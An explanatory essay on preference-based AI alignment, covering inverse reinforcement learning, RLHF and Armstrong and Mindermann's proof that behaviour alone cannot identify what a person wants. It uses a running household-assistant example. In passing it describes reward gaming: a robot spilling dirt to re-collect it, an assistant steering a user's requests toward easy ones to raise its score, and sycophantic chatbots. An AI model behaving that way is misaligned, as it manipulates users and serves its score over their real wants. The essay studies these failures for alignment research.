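# Why an AI told to "do what people want" can succeed with a crude model of people

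## What does it mean to tell an AI to do what people want?

Preference-based alignment is an approach to building AI systems that learn what people want and act to bring it about. Alignment is the wider project of getting an AI system to act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. "Values" is too vague a term to program with, so researchers usually substitute preferences and represent them as numbers that software can maximise. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the resulting family of views "preferentist", and they think it is dominant in the field but mistaken.

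An AI system cannot look up what a person prefers, so it relies on evidence (her choices, requests and ratings) and on a model of her that fits that evidence. A high score therefore shows that the system's actions rated well under the model, or that she reacted well to them. A system can get that score with a crude model of her, whether or not she got what she wanted.

### Why let the machine learn the goal?

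The older practice is for people to write down an objective and for the machine to optimise it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls this the standard model of AI in *If We Succeed*. It suits chess, where a designer can specify the whole goal by awarding 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Most tasks are not like that. A designer who wants a clean floor might reward a robot for the dirt it picks up, but the robot can then get more reward by spilling dirt and picking it up again, a textbook warning repeated in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that anyone on the street would say they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. But a car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers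 feel sick. Sadigh has often been stuck behind a self-driving car in San Francisco that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

Human employers face the same problem but barely notice it. In an analogy from Critch and Krueger, a chief executive asks an employee to help raise profits. She also hopes he won't hack a competitor's bank account or conspire to have her fired. She could never list everything she doesn't want him to do, so he has to work it out from context.

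In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as far as possible. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which includes commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. The uncertainty matters to Russell because it gives the machine a reason to consult people and to let them switch it off. He and his colleagues work out this idea in formal settings called assistance games. The open problems he lists include that people often act against their own preferences, and that a machine might gradually mould those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

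### One person and one household assistant

Suppose Ruth has a household assistant that cooks, shops and runs the heating. Every morning she asks it for coffee at eight. She would rather sleep through the night, and the coffee is part of the reason she doesn't, but she has never said so and may not have made the connection. There are five things to distinguish here.

- Her preferences: what she would rather have happen, whether or not she says so or acts on it. Sleeping well is one of them.
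- Her behaviour, which includes her requests. A request is what she actually asks the system for, in this case coffee at eight.
- The system's model of her. It might be very detailed, or it might amount to "Ruth likes coffee".
- The score, meaning the number that the system's training or planning pushes upward. It could be the model's prediction of how pleased she will be, or it could be the rating she taps in at the end of the day.
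- The system's power to change any of these. The assistant buys the groceries, talks to Ruth, and affects how well the dinner she asked for turns out, so it can alter her tastes, her requests, the data behind the model and the ratings.

Whether the assistant serves Ruth depends on her preferences, the only item in the list that the software neither records nor computes.

A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in every situation. Researchers write it as $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Ruth and the assistant each have a policy. A *reward function* gives a number $R(s,a)$ to each combination of situation and action, and researchers use it to represent what someone wants. In the usual set-up, an agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

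People pursue what they want imperfectly, so a model of a person also needs a *planner*, which turns wants into behaviour, including mistakes and biases. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) represents a planner as a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, so $p(R)=\pi$. If Ruth hates being late but is late every Tuesday, a forgetful planner explains her lateness without assuming that she likes being late. A *model of a person* is a planner and a reward function, or any learned stand-in for the person's choices or judgements.

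### From behaviour and ratings to a model

In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A typical algorithm guesses a reward function, computes what someone with that reward function would do, compares the result with what the person did, and adjusts the guess. Since nobody behaves perfectly, many versions assume that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The commonest formula makes the probability of a choice $c$ depend on its expected utility $U$ (how good the outcome is for the person):

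$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably a person picks the option they prefer. If coffee beats tea by one unit of utility, Ruth picks coffee 50% of the time at $\beta=0$, 73% at $\beta=1$ and 95% at $\beta=3$. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the method's largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

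Watching people is a slow way to learn some things. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out, it is much easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it oneself for several days while a machine looks on. And some tasks are hard for a person to demonstrate at all, though she can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built their method on that. Their software showed a person two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these picks, on the assumption that

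$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp \hat R_1}{\exp \hat R_1 + \exp \hat R_2}$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips. The agent meanwhile trained to maximise the predicted reward, which produced new clips to compare. A network of this kind, which learns from ratings or comparisons to predict how much people would approve of an output, is a *reward model*, and the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

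The system built by Christiano and colleagues models the human with the formula above, plus a flat 10% chance of answering at random. This is a very crude theory of human judgement, but it was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Whether a crude model is a defect therefore depends on what the system does with it.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then to rank alternative outputs. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model to score well on it. Labellers preferred the largest resulting model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model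 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Because the main test also measured labellers' preferences, the 85% is evidence about whether labellers approved of the outputs. The team tested truthfulness separately, and the new models improved on that too.

### The objective, written out

Let $D$ be the evidence about Ruth and $M$ the procedure that turns evidence into a model. The instruction "do what Ruth wants" then becomes:

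$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise } \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat U], \qquad \hat U = M(D)$$

Here $\hat U$ ("U-hat") is the estimate of how good things are for Ruth, and $\pi$ is the assistant's policy. Her actual utility $U$ appears nowhere. Nothing in the formula requires $\hat U$ to resemble it. One can bring $U$ back in by adding and subtracting it:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat U] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat U - U]$$

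The assistant can raise the left-hand side by making Ruth better off or by steering toward situations where the model overestimates how well off she is. A point gained either way counts the same in the maximisation.

Suppose the model gives one point for every morning with coffee at eight. Ruth's real utility is the same on 360 mornings of the year, but on the other five she has a fasting blood test, and coffee lowers her utility by 20 points because she has to go back another day. An assistant that always brews coffee scores 365 points under the model but gives Ruth $360 - 100 = 260$. An assistant that skips those five mornings gives Ruth 360 points but also scores only 360 under the model, so the objective selects the one that always brews.

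### Three routes to an easy success

The model may be trivial, fitting everything Ruth does but containing no real wants. The standard example gives every outcome a reward of zero. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no observation can refute this model, because any behaviour is as good as any other for an agent with no rewards. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still introduces inverse reinforcement learning as an ill-posed problem for this reason. If an assistant uses this model, every policy it could follow achieves the maximum score of zero.

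Rawat and Rust give a less obvious case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If Ruth has coffee on 90% of mornings and tea on 10%, coffee gets $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$ and tea gets $\log 0.1 \approx -2.30$. With these rewards and $\beta=1$, the noisy-choice formula gives 90% and 10%, a perfect fit. But the rewards only restate her record. They don't show whether she drinks coffee for the taste or to stay awake, which the assistant would need to know if the coffee ran out. Rawat and Rust note that reward functions which agree on all the existing data can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. In practice, IRL algorithms rarely return models that only restate the record, because their designers add rules to exclude them. Ng and Russell, for instance, favoured reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as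 possible from worse ones. These rules come from the designers' assumptions, not the data, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that a general preference for simple models cannot replace those assumptions.

An AI can also succeed with a model that includes people's wants but is too simple, so that it is right in ordinary cases and wrong in unusual ones. The coffee rule was of this kind. When a model's assumptions exclude the truth about the person, it is *misspecified*, and more data may not correct it. Russell's example is a chess player who blunders and loses. A program that assumes she is perfectly rational can't explain the loss as a mistake, so its best remaining explanation is that she preferred to lose. A model that leaves out what people believe can fail in the same way. Critch and Krueger imagine a doctor who prescribes penicillin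 to a patient with a known allergy. An intern who assumed she was fully informed would have to infer that the allergy had gone or that she meant to harm the patient, when it is more likely that she didn't know about the allergy.

The last way for an assistant to succeed is to change the person while its model of her stays the same. Suppose the score is the share of Ruth's dinner requests that turn out to her satisfaction. In January she asks for twenty dinners, ten plain and ten ambitious. The assistant manages all the plain ones and half of the others, so it scores 75%. After enough collapsed soufflés she asks only for omelettes, and by June the score is 100%. The assistant cooks no better than before, and only Ruth's requests have changed, since she would still rather have the soufflé. If she instead came to like omelettes best, which is the possibility on Russell's list, it would be harder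 to say what had gone wrong, because she would be getting what she now wants. An objective has an *influence incentive* when its best policies change what the person wants, compared with doing nothing. Ratings create a similar problem, since a chatbot can earn them with flattery, which researchers call sycophancy.

These failures need different remedies. To rule out trivial models, designers can add assumptions about how people choose, or collect a different kind of evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the same reward-maximising agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward function up to a constant. To correct a misspecified model, designers need a better account of human error and some allowance for the model being wrong. Neither remedy stops an assistant from influencing what people ask for. As long as the score counts satisfied requests, an assistant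 with a perfect model of Ruth could predict exactly how many failed soufflés it takes before she stops asking, so designers have to change the score or the assistant's power over her.

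## Can a model without real wants explain everything a person does?

A model without real wants can explain everything a person does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann give a one-line proof in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NeurIPS 2018). Most of the paper deals with a less obvious result, that preferring simple explanations of a person's behaviour isn't enough to work out what they want.

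### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair $(p,R)$ of planner and reward function. For simplicity, they assume that a policy $\pi$ picks exactly one action $\pi(s)$ in each situation $s$, and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. A pair is *compatible* with Ruth's behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy Ruth follows. Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

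To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function $R$, so that $p(R)=\pi$.

Suppose somebody claims that Ruth wants only a submarine. She drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and she has never shown any interest in submarines. The claim still fits the evidence if we combine it with a planner that returns coffee and tea for every possible want, because it then describes Ruth as wanting a submarine but being very bad at pursuing one.

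In the second half of the theorem, the planner is fixed instead. If that planner can produce Ruth's behaviour at all, some reward function will make it do so.

Watching her for longer can't help the AI, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows her whole policy. It knows what she does on ordinary days and what she would do in any other situation, however unlikely. Every compatible pair predicts all of this correctly, so no observation of her behaviour can favour one pair over another.

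Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which option is best, so it does no harm. Rawat and Rust describe a subtler family. Take any function $h$ that gives a number to each situation, let $\gamma$ be the factor by which an agent discounts the next step, and set

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. An agent that maximises $r_h$ behaves exactly like one that maximises $r$. Let $h$ be 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Ruth then collects $\gamma$ for walking in and, if she leaves one step later, pays 1, which discounting shrinks to $\gamma$. The two cancel, so her behaviour can't reveal whether walking into kitchens is a pleasure in itself. Watching her in a second environment can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but only if she maximises her reward, which is the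 assumption Armstrong and Mindermann give up.

Economists face a related difficulty. Their models explain choices by rewards and beliefs together, and Rawat and Rust report that without further restrictions, choices don't identify a unique combination of the two. Researchers can infer more when they already know one of them. For example, if they know that a player who serves in a game earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, they can infer what the player believes. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves a restricted version of this difficulty for language models that read someone's private archive. It shows that a longer record of passive observation need not identify the action that person would prefer.

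### Coffee in the morning, tea in the evening

Three compatible pairs are very easy to write down, which makes the submarine model harder to dismiss as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate, and they are trivial models in the sense of the previous section. Here they are for Ruth, with an assistant that chooses her drinks.

| Planner | Rewards in the morning | Rewards in the evening | What an assistant maximising the reward would serve |
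|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns Ruth's actual policy whatever the reward | coffee 0, tea 0 | coffee 0, tea 0 | anything at any time |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | coffee 1, tea 0 | coffee 0, tea 1 | coffee in the morning, tea in the evening |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | coffee −1, tea 0 | coffee 0, tea −1 | tea in the morning, coffee in the evening |

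All three models predict Ruth's choices perfectly. In the anti-greedy model, she has coffee at breakfast because she always picks the worse option, and coffee is worse. An assistant that relied on this model would try to help her by stopping her from having coffee.

The greedy model doesn't protect Ruth, although it looks safest because the assistant carries on as before. Its reward depends only on whether she follows her own policy. That policy covers every situation, so in a richer version of the model she earns the full point wherever she is. If the assistant locks her in the cellar, she will shout for help, and the score stays at 1 because her policy is to shout when locked in a cellar. The assistant therefore has no reason to lock her in, let her out, or do anything about her sleep.

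None of these models allows for ordinary mistakes. Ruth never does worse than she could have in the greedy and indifferent models, and she always does in the anti-greedy model. A useful model would have to specify which things she gets right and which she gets wrong.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann had reason to hope that preferring simplicity would help here too. They measure simplicity with *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A learner that applies Occam's razor in this form typically halves the prior probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of complexity.

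Start from any compatible pair, perhaps the right one. A very short program turns it into Ruth's policy, by applying $p$ to $R$. Another very short program turns the policy into a trivial model, for example by wrapping $\pi$ in a planner that ignores its input and attaching a reward of zero. Writing $p_\pi$ for that indifferent planner, we get

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

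for every compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the simplest. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the two short programs, and they don't grow with the complexity of the person. If the shortest description of Ruth's behaviour took a billion bits, the indifferent model might take a billion and a few hundred. The greedy model is just as cheap, because the rule "1 if the action is the one Ruth would take, otherwise 0" is also a short program once the policy is available.

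The razor has a second problem, which would remain even if someone banned the trivial models by name. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then applies $p$, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the right model is that Ruth wants to sleep well but overlooks what the coffee does. Reversing the sign of both her wants and her planner gives a second model, in which she wants to sleep badly and her planner works against her wants. The second model is about as complex as the right one and fits her behavior just as well.

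The noisy-choice formula from the previous section, for example, depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in utility. A model in which coffee is one unit better than tea and $\beta=3$ therefore predicts exactly the same choices as one in which coffee is one unit *worse* and $\beta=-3$. Designers rule out the second model by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, a very reasonable assumption that they didn't learn from Ruth's choices.

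Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. One could penalise programs that take a long time to run. This doesn't rule out the indifferent model, since its planner never uses the reward function, and it doesn't rule out the other two if a planner can read the reward function's code instead of just querying it. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't help, because zero is as simple as a reward function gets. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails too, because the greedy planner is a one-line search. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex also fails, because one could explain Ruth's mornings with the indifferent model and her evenings with the greedy one, and divide the complexity in whatever proportion the rule required.

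### How badly an assistant could do

Regret measures how much worse an outcome is than the best one available, according to a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies an agent that sees a reward signal which may be false. In one example, a household robot's sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower, giving it the maximum reward reading. The robot could bake cakes instead, but for all it can tell, the cake reading is the faulty one and the shower really is that good.

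Their theorem covers the case where designers treat any true reward function, and any distortion of it, as possible. Whatever policy the agent follows, its worst-case regret is then at least half of the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof uses a mirror image, much like the pair of minus signs. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent acts for $t$ steps. In some world the best policy earns $M$ in true reward, the worst earns $m$, and the agent's own policy earns $G$. Now replace every true reward $r$ by $1-r$, and change the distortion so that the agent sees exactly the same readings as before. The agent can't tell the difference, so it behaves in the same way and earns $t-G$. The best available total is now $t-m$. Its regret is $M-G$ in the original world and

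$$(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$$

in the mirrored one. These add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is half of $M-m$ or more. Choosing the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the best possible assistant would earn Ruth 100 points in a year and the worst would earn her 0. An assistant that earns her 70 has a regret of 30. If her true wants are the exact reverse, the same behavior earns her 30, and the regret is 70. An assistant can guarantee a regret of no more than 50 only by aiming for exactly 50 points, which is an odd goal for an assistant.

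For Armstrong and Mindermann, the person's behaviour replaces the faulty signal, since it is a distorted version of what she would do if she pursued her wants perfectly. Their introduction describes the potential regret as near-maximal, but the bound they state is half the maximum. That bound is also a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including one on which Ruth hates everything she appears to enjoy. Most people would rightly give that possibility a negligible probability, but they would be relying on something other than her behaviour. Everitt and colleagues respond to their own theorem by assuming that designers have made certain situations safe from distortion and that only a limited number of the others are affected. All their positive results depend on these assumptions.

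### What is proved and what is argued

The results on simplicity hold for a "reasonable" programming language. The length of the shortest program for something depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the right model of Ruth. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the operations that build the trivial and negated models add at most a small constant to a program's length. That makes the result close to true by definition, so the important question is whether ordinary languages qualify. I think they clearly do, since each operation takes a line or two of code.

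The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the right model is longer than the trivial ones. One argument concerns the anchoring bias, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good model of a person would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as rational. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about a well-known puzzle over gambles after hearing an argument. Finally, thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for several thousand years without finding one.

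The anchoring argument is weaker than it seems. Ruth's policy already contains all her anchoring effects, including the difference between chocolate and wine. It doesn't include the information that they are mistakes, and nobody has shown how many bits that would add. Perhaps the most compact way to generate human behaviour is to start with wants and a flawed way of pursuing them. In that case the right model could be as short as any other, and a learner that always chose the shortest model might choose it. But it would be only a few bits shorter than the trivial models and its own negation, and using a different language to describe the models could change which one is shortest.

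In his introduction to Armstrong's forum post on the theorem, Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He finds the result suggestive, but it does not clearly extend to the complexity penalties that engineers use when they train networks.

### Would it help to look inside?

Perhaps we can tell what someone wants from the mechanism behind their behaviour, if the behaviour alone isn't enough. Armstrong tests this with an agent so simple that we can describe its entire program. The agent has two buttons, B0 and B1, and an outsider controls a third button, X. The agent presses B0 every turn until someone presses X, then switches to B1, and switches back if someone presses X again. After a fixed number of turns, it shuts off.

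One could say the agent wants to press B0, and X overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery. One could equally say it wants to press B1, and X frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or one could say it enjoys whichever button it is pressing, and X changes its tastes. Suppose an AI that wants to help the agent controls X for 100 turns. On the first reading, the AI should never press X, which gives the agent 100 points, compared with none if the AI presses X at the start. On the second reading, those scores are reversed. On the third, the agent gets 100 either way.

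A commenter suggested checking whether pressing X harms the agent's evolutionary fitness, since that would show that X had damaged the agent. This test assumes that an agent wants whatever is good for its fitness, which isn't true of most people who use contraception.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more hopeful example about poker. Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has four tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That works only if the variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. In a later forum post, *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*,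 Armstrong maintains that even an agent's full algorithm is not enough to establish what it wants.

This kind of ambiguity is harmless in physics. If two theories of gravity make identical predictions, no data will ever separate them, but as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, a physicist could use either one. An assistant can't use the greedy and anti-greedy models interchangeably, because they predict exactly the same behavior from Ruth but imply different choices about what to give her for breakfast.

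### How people manage it

The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people regularly judge each other's wants and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that were not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise.

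Armstrong argues in *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2* that humans evolved very similar ways of inferring one another's motives. He points out that these misfire when people attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. He expects that humans and aliens would misread each other no matter how much information they had. In *Dehumanisation errors* he describes a rough "universal human theory of mind" and counts a judgement about someone's wants as an error when it departs from this theory. People's versions of the theory don't agree perfectly, so he accepts that some uncertainty will always remain.

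The theorem still holds, but this makes it less alarming. If people have the missing assumptions, a machine might learn them from people, and language models may already have learned many of them from human writing.

One reader of Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, though they could have stabbed themselves instead. The negated reward functions imply that the reader wanted the stabbing, so this one choice is enough to discard them. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and by the time someone has excluded them all, they have more or less written the right one by hand. The reader answered that one good test can exclude a huge number of bad candidates at once, and compared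 Armstrong's pessimism to deciding that an equation must be very hard because zero doesn't solve it. That seems a fair criticism, since the theorem rules out one general-purpose assumption but doesn't show how many specific ones would be enough. Armstrong also wrote that he wants to make inverse reinforcement learning work.

### Teaching the concept with labelled examples

Another reply, which does without planners and reward functions, comes from a commenter on *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*. The commenter is evidently steve2152, whom Armstrong credits in his follow-up post with a point made in the same thread. The commenter imagines a new factory worker whose colleague keeps announcing that the Big Machine is "flooping". Nobody defines the word, but the machine usually makes a certain noise when it floops, and it often has a loose belt, so the worker eventually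 learns what flooping is, apart from some edge cases. An AI could learn "wants to take a walk" and "wants to be accepted" in the same way, from examples that people have labelled, and eventually form a general concept of wanting.

Armstrong objected to an earlier version of this proposal, which used doorknobs. He wrote that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that observers put on agents. The commenter didn't think the proposal contradicted the theorem, and it doesn't, because the labels carry the human interpretation and so supply the normative assumptions that behaviour alone leaves out. But the labels can't supply an answer in the edge cases, where the people doing the labelling don't have one.

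Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) put a version of this into practice in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They cite the theorem as a reason that methods using behaviour alone need strong assumptions. They instead train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer what an agent is after directly from what the agent does, without an explicit planner. They prove that, with unlimited data and under several conditions, the method does as well as the behaviour allows. One important condition is that the behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as the behaviour in training.

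They tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations of each and 10,000 situations per task labelled with their rewards. In some reaching tasks the demonstrator always reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. This is a simple case of the problem of the two minus signs. The labels solved it, because the network could learn the error and undo it. In a harder task the demonstrator only gestured toward the place where an object should go and never picked it up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less.

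The labels were easy to produce because the simulator contained the true rewards. Nobody has a table of Ruth's true rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues call the case where rewards must be estimated an important open problem, and their method depends heavily on the labels. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, the score on a pick-and-place test fell to 0.02, from 0.78 with the full set. When the labels didn't cover every situation a policy might reach, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit.

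### What this means for real systems

The theorem doesn't show that any trained system has adopted a trivial model. It concerns a learner with no assumptions beyond simplicity, and engineers don't build learners like that. The noisy-choice formula with a positive $\beta$ excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. Designers need other rules to exclude rewards that merely restate the record of a person's behavior. Reward models trained on ratings also depend on the normative assumption that people tend to pick the output they think is better.

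These assumptions let designers get around the theorem, but they can be false. A reply to Armstrong's post gives an example. If designers build an AI to assume that people are better than chance at getting what they want, but human actions are making a dystopia more likely than random actions would, the AI would have to infer that people want the dystopia.

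## What goes wrong when the model of a person is too simple?

The noisy-choice formula makes the probability of picking an option proportional to $\exp(\beta U)$. Under this formula, people make mistakes at random, and make fewer when more is at stake. But many real mistakes are systematic, and a program that uses the formula will treat those as things people want.

### Biscuits and fruit

Suppose Ruth has a snack every afternoon, a biscuit on 80% of days and fruit on the other 20%. Under the formula, the ratio of the two probabilities is

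$$\frac{P(\text{biscuit})}{P(\text{fruit})} = \exp\big(\beta\,(U_{\text{biscuit}}-U_{\text{fruit}})\big)$$

With $\beta=1$, a biscuit is therefore worth $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$ more to her than fruit.

But the biscuits are in a tin on the counter, and the fruit is in a drawer in the fridge. A second model adds a temptation term of 2 to the exponent for any food in sight, which affects what she picks but not how good the food is for her. Now $1.39 = (U_{\text{biscuit}}-U_{\text{fruit}})+2$, so fruit is worth 0.61 more than a biscuit. Both models predict that she picks biscuits 80% of the time, but an assistant using the first would keep the tin full and on the counter, while one using the second would hide the tin and put a fruit bowl on the counter.

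The assistant could test this by swapping the two foods. The first model predicts that Ruth will still take biscuits 80% of the time, while the second predicts 7%. If she switches to fruit, that rules out the first model, but a third still fits, in which food tastes better to Ruth when she has been looking at it, so that the 2 belongs in her utility. It makes the same predictions as the second model for every arrangement of the kitchen, but it can lead to different advice. In a hot week when the fruit has to stay in the fridge, an assistant using the second model would hide the tin as well, which would raise her share of fruit from 20% to 65%. An assistant using the third would leave the tin out, because a biscuit she can see is worth more to her than anything she can't. Rearranging the kitchen can't show which model is right, since they differ only in whether they treat the pull of visible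 food as a mistake.

### Why predicting people well is not enough

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, makes this point with a thought experiment in "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". He supposes we have unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this problem "easy" because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it is still wide open.

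Christiano argues that an assistant needs more than an accurate model of a person to make better decisions than that person does, although in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. A perfectly accurate model of Ruth only allows an assistant to do what Ruth would do, which means handing her a biscuit four days out of five. To do better, the assistant needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so that it can drop those and keep the rest. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. The usual training methods can't produce one, because they reward accuracy, and a model can be accurate without separating good decisions from bad ones. He also doubts there is a clean answer to find. The most likely principled answer to what the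 human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for.

Christiano nevertheless calls it particularly promising to infer people's goals and then help with them. People are nearly rational in narrow tasks, and a simple model of their errors is nearly right, so this approach can work for driving from one place to another. He doesn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

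In an essay on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans show how a program can accurately predict what a person does and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her real goal could predict all 100, but only if every detail is right. If small errors about her plans reduce its accuracy to 98%, a learner that selects for accuracy will end up with the model in which she enjoys boring tasks. The longer people work toward a goal before reaching it, the less accuracy a model gains by including that goal.

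Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable, but not reliable, to expect a model with the right goal to also predict finer details, such as which chapters a student revises. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that predicted text best didn't use this structure. Today's much larger models don't have it built in either. The model in which the student likes boredom does eventually fail, because it predicts that she'll ignore a shortcut to her goal if one appears. By then, though, the assistant may have spent some time finding her more boring tasks.

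Other cases involve missing information. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes he knew the opening hours will conclude that he wanted a walk. If a woman keeps resetting her password, the program might infer that she likes resetting it. Even deciding what counts as an action involves a theory of the mind. If a pilot hits an attacker by reflex, it isn't obvious that the blow reflects the pilot's values.

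Collecting more of the usual data doesn't fix these problems. Internet companies have short snapshots of many people but few continuous records of individual lives, and the long records they do have cover only what happens online. A student's log might show months of reading course notes but nothing about the exam or the job that followed.

Steinhardt and Evans end with the example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about his health. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well in a very wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. They still think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. People can tell addiction from enjoyment because they have experienced both, but Steinhardt and Evans don't see how to state that experience as a formal assumption.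 One possible solution they mention is to give more weight to choices people make after long reflection or expert advice, but they say turning this into a workable algorithm is still a hard problem.

### Putting the mistakes into the model

The obvious response is to use a better theory of how people choose. Steinhardt and Evans test this on a simulated procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. Doing the task lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the program has to infer how much she values having it done. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never. After Alice has put it off for six days, a program that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the program attributes her behavior to noise, and its estimate returns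 roughly to where it started. A second program allows for the possibility that Alice is a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives extra weight to the immediate, so that tedious work always seems better left until tomorrow. This program never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

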